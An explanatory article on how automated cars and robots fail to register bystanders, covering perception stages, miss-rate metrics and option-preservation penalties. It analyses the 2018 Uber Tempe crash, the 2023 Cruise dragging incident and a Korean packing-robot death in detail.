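# Failures to detect or correctly classify bystanders as agents

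## What it means for a system to register a bystander

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

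A bystander is a person who is affected by a machine's actions but neither uses nor operates the machine. Most of the people an automated car or delivery robot encounters are bystanders. A machine registers a bystander when it represents her as a person or agent in a way that changes what the machine does. A correct label in a log file does not protect her if no later step of the software uses it.

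### The stages at which a person can drop out

Engineers have traditionally built such machines as a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual layout for cars. Sensors collect raw data, a perception module finds and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds, and a planning module picks a path for the controls to follow. Each module works from the output of the one before, so if an early module misses a person, the later ones usually miss them too.

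This section uses a slightly finer division into six stages: sensing, detection, classification, tracking, prediction and entry into the objective. The running example is a delivery robot in the corridor of an apartment building. Woven by Toyota has built one, and *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in some detail. It is 125 cm tall, moves at 0.4 metres per second and carries parcels to storage units attached to residents' apartments. When it registers a person ahead within eight metres, it moves from the middle of the corridor to the left side. The failures below are invented examples for a robot of this general kind, not incidents from the paper's trials.

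Sensing is the physical capture of signals, such as light on a camera chip or the returning laser pulses that a lidar uses to measure distance. The Toyota robot has four fisheye cameras and two lidars that scan a flat plane 30 cm above the floor. Sensing fails when a resident stands around the corner and no signal from her reaches the robot. *Watch out! There may be a Human* (2022) introduced the term "invisible humans" for such people and an algorithm that finds where someone might suddenly emerge. That is about the best a planner can do, since no classifier can recognise a person who is absent from the data. For the same reason, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes a blind region, an area that the perception system fails to observe, from the missed detection of a single object.

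Detection means noticing that something is there, before deciding what it is. It fails when a resident in a grey coat stands against a grey wall, in full view of the cameras, and the software registers only the wall. In practice, detection and classification often happen in one step. The Toyota robot, for example, uses YOLOv7, an off-the-shelf neural network that draws boxes around people in the camera images.

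Classification assigns a detected object to a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or unknown. On the Toyota robot, a second, smaller network sorts the lidar points inside each box into "person" and "not person" so that the software can locate the person in the corridor. If a resident carries a tall carton in front of her, the robot might classify her as furniture at this stage. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a similar mistake on the road, where the system confuses a pedestrian with a stationary object, which can lead to a manoeuvre that is quite wrong for the situation.

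Tracking links observations of the same thing over time. Detectors can miss a person in some frames, and a tracker fills the gaps. Shiba and colleagues use a simple version, a filter that keeps a running estimate of whether anyone is in front of the robot. Because it estimates only whether someone is there, it does not distinguish two neighbours walking side by side from one. A fuller tracker keeps a separate record for each person. It fails when a resident passes behind a pillar and the software starts a new record on the far side, losing her earlier speed and direction.

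Prediction uses the record to forecast the bystander's movement. A corridor robot needs very little prediction, but a car needs more. Prediction fails, for example, when a resident pauses at her door, the software forecasts no movement, and she then steps into the robot's path.

The last stage is entry into the objective, the quantity that the planner tries to maximize or minimize. The Toyota robot drives with "no explicit social behavior" if the filter's belief that someone is there stays below a set threshold. Above the threshold, the planner adds a term to the objective that favors routes along the left side of the corridor. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes another small robot, whose planning software receives the position and velocity of tracked objects through a message channel named "/people". If the channel is empty, the planner treats the corridor as empty.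 A person can also be detected and still not count, if the objective leaves her out. For example, a robot that correctly locates a resident and forecasts her movement will still wait for the lift right in front of her door if its objective contains only delivery time.

A robot can still avoid hitting a person who has dropped out of the chain. The Toyota robot has six short-range depth cameras, used only to avoid collisions, that work on anything solid. It therefore avoids an unregistered resident as it would a laundry cart, but does not change lanes early for her. Shiba and colleagues had 42 company employees walk past the robot in a mock-up corridor. In head-on encounters, the early lane change scored significantly higher for safety and smoothness than driving on, slowing down or stopping close by. One participant felt secure when the robot seemed to recognise him or her, and worried when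 it did not. At blind corners, where the robot could not use its long detection range, no behaviour was clearly best. Treating a person as an obstacle mostly affects comfort at 0.4 metres per second, but it is much more serious at the speed of a car, which has to begin braking long before the obstacle is close.

Some newer systems do not separate these stages. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace the shift to end-to-end models, in which a single network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. By their account, Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its driving software, which dropped thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Such a network still has to do something equivalent to finding people and anticipating what they will do, so the six stages remain a fair description of the task, though they are less accurate about how the software is built. After a failure, an investigator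 can look up the label that a modular system gave to the person, but an end-to-end system may not have produced one.

### Misses and false alarms

At any given moment the corridor either contains a person or does not, and the robot either registers one or does not. That gives four combinations:

| | A person is there | No person is there |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot registers a person** | Hit: it moves aside for a resident | False alarm: it moves aside for a coat stand |
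| **The robot registers no person** | Miss: it stays in the middle of the corridor as a resident approaches | Correct rejection: it drives on down an empty corridor |

A miss, in other words, is a real person whom the machine does not register as a person (a false negative). A false alarm is something that is not a person or agent but that the machine registers as one (a false positive). The miss rate is the share of the people really present that a detector fails to find:

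miss rate = people missed ÷ (people found + people missed)

If forty residents walk past and the robot registers thirty-eight of them, its miss rate is 5%.

The fraction depends on some choices about counting. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule for camera images. The detector draws a box and gives it a confidence score. The pedestrian counts as found if the score exceeds a chosen threshold and the area shared by the drawn box and the true box is more than half of the total area they cover together. A box that fits too poorly therefore counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

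The miss rate does not count false alarms, so a detector that put "person" boxes over the whole image could reach a miss rate of zero and be useless. Researchers therefore report miss rates at a given level of false alarms. The standard benchmark figure averages the miss rate over nine such levels, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

A detector's miss rate also depends on which people the test counts as present. The most common test set for pedestrian detectors leaves out people who appear very small or are largely hidden behind other things. Feifel and colleagues found that its rules also excluded some pedestrians standing directly in front of the car, who are the most important to include. In their comparison, the detector F2DNet had an average miss rate of 8.7% on the standard set and 32.6% on heavily occluded pedestrians.

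The miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A detector with a 5% miss rate per image might miss each resident in one frame out of twenty, and a filter like the Toyota robot's would compensate for those gaps. Another detector with the same rate might never detect one particular resident in twenty, leaving her unregistered for as long as she lives in the building.

Misses and false alarms also do different kinds of harm. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore measure them separately. They measure false alarms by the speed a car loses to phantom objects, and misses by the peak braking it would need because of an object it had missed. On two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error, so a raw count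 of errors is a poor measure of danger. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, contrast safety, the absence of hazardous situations, with availability, the machine's ability to do its job. False alarms reduce availability, as when a delivery robot stops for every coat stand and so delivers few parcels.

### Leaving people's possibilities intact

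Even if the robot has registered the resident, it still needs some way of taking her into account, and its designers do not know what she wants. She may be going to the lift or the laundry room, or she may be about to turn back for her keys. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that bystanders' aims vary widely and that an assistant often does not know them.

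Designers can avoid guessing whether anyone will be affected by adding an option-preservation penalty, a term in the machine's objective that lowers its score when it reduces what others could still do or achieve. A robot that parks across the laundry-room door then loses points even if nobody had washing to do that day. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) argues for a broader approach of this kind, on the grounds that designers will always leave things out when they write an objective. In this approach, the machine weighs the future welfare and agency of others alongside its own reward. In the paper's simulated workshop, the factory has a single key. An agent that optimizes only its own reward finishes its task and leaves with the key, so the next agent cannot work. If its objective also gives a small weight to the next agent's prospects, it returns the key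 before leaving.

"What others could still do" is undefined until someone decides who the others are. One version of the method makes this decision explicit with a numbered list of agents, each with a weight. A resident missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, so the robot can shut her in without lowering its score.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the list of individuals with a probability distribution over value functions, where a value function scores how good each state of the world is for somebody's purposes. This version makes no assumption about how many individuals there are. They leave open where the distribution should come from, but suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. All of these reflect the people whom somebody has already observed or thought of, so the distribution can leave people out just as a list can. If only one resident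 uses the ramp by the side door, and she was away during the weeks of observation, the distribution may contain no value function that scores a blocked ramp as worse than a clear one.

Some penalties need no list of others because they measure only the machine's own future abilities. They protect people only where people's needs coincide with the machine's. A robot that must stay able to reach every room will keep the corridor clear, which happens to suit the residents. But it cannot climb stairs, so it has no reason to keep the stairwell clear for them.

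Yang and colleagues tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant's objective leaves her out. They simulated a small grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant, and trained the assistant to help only the user. The assistant could observe the bystander's position but not her goals. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In 27% to 96% of the layouts, the bystander's actions had less influence on what happened next than they did with an assistant that acted at random. The percentage depended on what the assistant could do and how its objective represented the user's interests. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner. These are toy worlds of five squares by five, and the percentages count the layouts in which the bystander lost influence rather than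 how much she lost. The results do show that even perfect detection does not protect a bystander if the assistant's objective leaves her out.

### Two errors that look similar

A machine can register a person and still treat her badly because it infers her goal incorrectly. For example, a robot predicts that a resident will continue to the lift, clears that path, and blocks the door she was heading for. It can also register her but overestimate what she can do. The robot leaves a forty-centimetre gap beside a parcel trolley and classes the corridor as passable, although a resident in a wheelchair, unlike most people, could not get through. An option-preservation penalty does not correct this error, because the penalty depends on an estimate of what she can do. Yang and colleagues name this as an obstacle to protecting several bystanders at once, because the assistant would have to determine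 which actions are open to each of them.

Unlike a failure to register, both errors can show up as a wrong forecast. If the robot forecasts that the resident will walk one way and she walks the other, the software can detect the mismatch and revise the forecast. It can't do this when it has no entry for her, because it has made no forecast that her behaviour could contradict.

### Persons and agents

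"Person" and "agent" are different categories that usually coincide. A person is a human being. An agent, roughly, is something whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. The resident walking to the lift is both. If she faints in the corridor, she is still a person, but for the next few minutes her behaviour doesn't look like the pursuit of a goal. A second delivery robot coming the other way is an agent, because it has a destination, but it is not a person. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues extend "others" further, to include reactive processes such as climate and waterways.

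Software can separate the two categories without anyone having planned it. According to the NTSB, once Uber's system had classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally assigned that object the goal of traveling with the traffic. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate the pedestrian's path from her observed speed as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. A machine that looks for human shapes will therefore miss different people than one that looks for goal-directed movement, and only the first would detect the resident on the floor.

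## A person detected but never classified as one: the Tempe crash of 2018

At about 9:58 p.m. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across the northbound lanes of Mill Avenue. Uber's test car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, was approaching in the right-hand lane at just under the 45 mph limit. The car logged each label the software gave her and each path it predicted, so investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds almost step by step. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

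| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, none needed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Up the left lane, next to the car's | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Flips between vehicle and other | Flips between static and up the left lane | None |
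| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Up the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, plan for a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel |
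| 0 | 39 | | | Impact |

The software labelled unknown objects "other". Nearly all of the drop in speed was for a planned right turn at the next junction and was unrelated to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### What the sensors picked up

According to the car's log, radar detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the software kept tracking something at her position until the car hit her. This rules out the common account that the car did not see her. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

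The shortcut probably comes partly from the dashcam video, in which Herzberg appears, shoes first, only about two seconds before the impact. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). But the video makes the road look much darker than it was. Four nights later, Tempe police had an officer in dark clothes stand with a bicycle at the edge of the road. A colleague driving the same car slowly towards her could see her from 637 feet. NTSB investigators at the scene found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough. Radar and lidar do not depend on street lights.

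So sensing and detection worked, and the trouble began with classification.

### How a detection became a miss

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The goal depended on the object's label. For a bicycle, as for a vehicle, the goal was normally to follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new.

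The software changed Herzberg's label five times, not counting several switches between "vehicle" and "other" in the middle of the sequence. The first change shows most clearly how relabeling could discard usable measurements. The radar had produced an estimate of her speed 5.6 seconds before impact. Less than half a second later, at 5.2 seconds, the lidar detected an unknown object. The software treated it as new, with no history or known velocity, and predicted that it would stay where it was.

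Losing the history was only part of the problem. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", and for most of that time the software had some history to work with. It still predicted that the bicycle would continue up the left lane, while Herzberg was walking across that lane towards the car's lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it associated with the label than to about a second of sideways movement.

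Objects labeled "other", by contrast, got no goal, and the software treated their current position as fixed. It did not count them as possible obstacles unless that position lay directly in the car's path. This was partly reasonable, because software that cannot identify an object cannot tell where such objects usually go, but it can still measure where the object is going now. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and labeled "other", the software planned to pass a stationary object on its right. She was walking to the right, so the plan was useless within 0.3 seconds.

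Classifying her as a pedestrian would probably have saved her, but only if the software had kept that label. Because she was away from a crosswalk, the software would have assigned her no goal and would have predicted her path from her observed velocity. If it had switched to and from "pedestrian" as it did with "vehicle", it would have discarded her history and could not have used that velocity.

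The NTSB is not quite consistent about why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In its narrative of the crash, it attributes the failure to where she was crossing, because the design did not allow for jaywalking. In its analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect one to cross midblock, and that it separately failed to identify her because identifying objects is hard. The analysis fits the rest of the description better, since the crosswalk rule concerned goals rather than labels, but it does not explain exactly why the classifier failed. Part of the reason may be that a person walking beside a bicycle, side-on to the car, is a less common shape than either a pedestrian or a cyclist, but the NTSB did not establish this.

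Uber could have foreseen a midblock crossing at this spot. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with four signs telling people not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software could not anticipate them.

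In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, the safety engineer Driscoll (2019) asked why developers of autonomous vehicles care so much about classification. He argued that for now there are only two kinds of object, those the car must not hit and those it can safely hit, such as blown snow or a plastic bag. He was replying to Peter Ladkin, another safety engineer, who had pointed out that Uber's restarts left no room for a rule to avoid any object on a collision course, whatever it was. Ladkin thought a decent hazard analysis would have caught both this and the missing category for jaywalkers.

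Driscoll's two classes are too few for ordinary driving. A car at 45 mph has to act on where things will be in several seconds, and a parked van and a child on the pavement need different forecasts even when both are still. Ladkin's point still holds, because a label can improve a forecast without being necessary for one. When the label was uncertain, Uber's system discarded information that its sensors had already supplied.

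### The last 1.2 seconds

By the time the software placed Herzberg in the car's lane, it had detected what Uber's design classed as an emergency. Uber defined this as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it used the delay because it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

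That fear had some basis. Ladkin, in the message that Driscoll was answering, noted that a car which brakes hard where no human driver would is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking. Still, waiting to brake endangers people who really are in the road.

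When the second was over, the software checked again whether it could avoid the collision within its two limits. If so, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Under these rules, the software declared an emergency only when a collision was already unavoidable within its limits. It then let the car travel for another second, about 20 metres at 45 mph, before checking whether the collision was avoidable within the same limits. It would still be unavoidable unless the person in the road had moved out of the way or a new path had opened up. In practice, the software left hard braking in an emergency almost entirely to the operator.

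How much did this matter to Herzberg? The following is a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, not one made by the NTSB. Stopping from 45 mph (20.1 m/s) at a steady 7 m/s² takes

distance = v² ÷ 2a = 20.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres,

which the car covers in about 1.4 seconds at its original speed. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds were left. The car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 23 metres from the point of impact, so it was already too late to stop at 7 m/s². It was not too late to slow down a great deal:

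impact speed = √(v² − 2ad) = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 23.2) ≈ 7 m/s, or about 16 mph.

That result assumes that full braking arrives instantly, which the jerk limit did not allow. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time left. The same sum for several kinds of braking, each starting 1.2 seconds out, gives:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
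|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits in March 2018) | 34 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (the jerk limit Uber adopted later) | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 16 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (0.92 g, what police measured for this car on this road) | Stops about 2 metres short |

The car was already slowing slightly, so the true distance was about a metre shorter and the middle three speeds should be up to 2 mph higher. Real brakes also take a moment to take effect, so the last row is a best case.

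Removing action suppression, which gets most of the attention in accounts of the crash, would have changed little by itself, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not avoid. If Uber had dropped both rules and kept its two limits, the car would have hit her only about 5 mph more slowly. The jerk limit mattered more. A car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 16 mph it has about a sixth of the energy it has at 39 mph, which is a large difference for the person in front of it.

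The software lost the most time earlier. With both limits in force, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment it was still forecasting that a bicycle would ride up the next lane, and because of this error it missed its last chance to stop the car within those limits.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

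After the crash, some press accounts, including one in Fortune (2019), reported that the car had been running with its automatic braking disabled to avoid erratic behaviour. The car had two separate automatic braking systems. Uber's own emergency braking had the restrictions described above. Volvo's City Safety, a standard feature of the XC90, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake if the driver did nothing. Uber's cars switched City Safety off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

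The two companies gave technical reasons for this. Both sets of radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Ladkin had some sympathy, writing that if two safety systems run at once, someone has to analyse all the ways they might interact, which can be an enormous job. But he thought changing the frequencies would have been the better choice.

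Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on the video. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop short of her. She had nearly walked clear in the actual crash. The damage to the front of the car was slightly towards the passenger side, which suggests she had already passed the middle of it.

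The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. City Safety's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was doing 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, just above that limit. But an outside test supports Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The car's original braking system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life. Uber broke no federal rule by turning it off, since no federal standard required a car to have one.

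### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It started again in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber's engineers had rewritten most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and used them together with the label to predict a path. It could also assign crossing midblock as a pedestrian's goal. Uber shortened action suppression in steps and then removed it, and the car would now brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had first moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority when both triggered braking.

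At the NTSB's request, Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the company, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Stopping in the remaining 80 metres or so would require a deceleration of roughly 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking and about a third of the old limit. The car would not have needed emergency braking, so the changes to that system would have made no difference.

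The rerun is good evidence that the sensor data contained enough information to recognise her. It's weaker evidence about any particular fix, because the September version included other changes and Uber's engineers by then knew exactly which case their software had failed on. It also doesn't show how the new version would have handled another unusual pedestrian.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms. That was at 25 mph, however, and may not have held at 45 mph, Uber's maximum testing speed at the time of the crash. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 metres from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, so the system has to make far fewer early predictions at the lower speed.

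### How much the misclassification explains

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the distracted operator and did not mention classification. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

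The evidence against the operator is strong. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before the impact. So for most of the time when braking would have saved Herzberg, neither the operator nor the software was responding to her.

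Investigators also worked out what an attentive driver could have done. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a bend, and even a careful driver might have missed someone so far to the left. At 3.9 seconds, it was on the straight and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. The NTSB concluded that a driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and start braking. This estimate looks cautious, because the agency seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. A car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time, so a driver probably had about a second more.

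But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, yet supervisors rarely checked the videos from the driver-facing cameras. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

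Senior board members placed more responsibility on Uber than the board's statement of probable cause does. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported. In Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*, he describes the software's and the operator's failures as symptoms of a deeper problem. The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident because he considered everything about it predictable except the exact time and place. He also held Herzberg partly responsible. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, and she was legally required to yield to traffic, though Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians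 wherever they are. The board could not determine whether she misjudged the car's speed or expected it to slow down for her.

One way to judge how much the classification failure mattered is to change one thing at a time and ask whether Herzberg would have lived. She very probably would have if the system had given her a correct and stable label, if the operator had been attentive, or if Volvo's automatic emergency braking had been active. Removing only action suppression would have changed little, because the rule against hard braking in an unavoidable collision would still have applied. If Uber had also removed that rule, the car would still have hit her at about 34 mph. If the only change had been to keep the tracking history, the outcome is hard to predict, because the goal attached to "bicycle" might still have dominated the forecast.

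The misclassification was therefore necessary for the death, since the car would almost certainly have slowed down in time without it, but it was not sufficient. The NTSB left it out of the probable cause because it reasoned that a system under development is bound to make mistakes, so what matters is whether something else is there to catch them. That is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but it understates a fault in the software separate from the wrong label. Classifiers will always get some people wrong, and Uber had built a system that also lost track of a person's speed and direction when it mislabelled them, which made it much less likely to brake for them.

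### The criminal case

Prosecutors never charged Uber. In March 2019 the attorney for Yavapai County, who had taken over the case from Maricopa County, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, Fortune reported. She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020 and pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Her lawyers argued that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out alone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had left the field by then, having announced in 2020 the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4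 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

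## Other ways a person goes unregistered

In Tempe, the sensors detected Herzberg, but the classifier failed to identify her correctly. Other people have been missed at earlier or later stages, and a better classifier would not have protected all of them.

### Registered, then lost: San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on Fifth Street in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, along with a law firm's investigation of how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

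For most of the encounter, Cruise's software did better than Uber's. It classified the woman as a pedestrian 38.3 seconds before the car hit her, then tracked her as she crossed one street, waited at the corner and set off across the next against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Her path took her through the car's lane, but the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car kept accelerating. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, which he considers inconsistent with California's rules for approaching a crosswalk.

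Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, so she stopped in the next lane, with a Nissan coming towards her. The software was forecasting paths for her and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's own impact, those forecasts were consistent with the two colliding. But the software compared forecasts only with the Cruise car's planned path and did not consider that two other road users might hit each other, so the car did not slow down.

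The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within the next second, as she tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, the Cruise software began to lose both its classification and its track of her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, when the car was 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) from the point of impact. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. At 0.25 seconds before impact, it commanded the car to brake and steer because it had detected occupied space ahead. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, only 0.5 mph slower than before it braked.

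Ladkin found that Uber's software lacked the kind of rule that makes a car brake for occupied space, whatever occupies it. Cruise's software had such a rule, which made the car brake, but too late. It also had a cautious rule for the aftermath of a collision, which treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, including objects the software could not classify. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable label did not contribute to what the car did next.

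The car dragged her because its software misjudged where she was. To choose a response, the software used the object's track just before the impact to infer which side of the car had made contact. By then she was so close and so low that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, which detected only a raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the software recorded a side impact. It ranked side impacts as less severe, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove on with her underneath, at up to 7.7 mph.

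A side camera captured her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body was holding the car back, which made one wheel's rotation drift out of step with the others. The software in effect treated this as a mechanical fault, and 5.8 seconds after the impact it entered a degraded state that made the car stop. Cruise's remote operators, who might have recognised what was happening, connected when the car was already pulling over.

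Koopman says the car behaved as if it had forgotten her. He argues that its recent data showed a pedestrian who had probably just been struck and had then vanished from tracking, and that this alone should have kept the car still until a human approved further movement. His account is compatible with Exponent's, which identified the input that was wrong. Koopman's objection is to a design in which one wrong input could outweigh half a minute of correct ones. Uber's software had a similar weakness, since it discarded a person's history whenever her label changed.

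Exponent's analysis is unclear about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake request 0.78 seconds before impact would just have prevented contact. She landed at that moment, so a car that waited for her to enter its lane would have had to brake immediately. But Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, allowing 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. That seems fair to human drivers, but it is a weaker defence of software that had already been tracking her for 35 seconds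 when the Nissan hit her.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023 and estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that 100% of them had the defect. It said the problem could arise after a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground", and that an updated car would have stayed where it was. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had been investigating the broader question of whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA (2025) closed that investigation without a finding on this question, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had stopped operating.

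### Taken for an object: South Korea, November 2023

On 7 November 2023 an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in South Gyeongsang province. The robot moved boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot's sensors. The arm pushed his upper body against the conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that according to police the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box.

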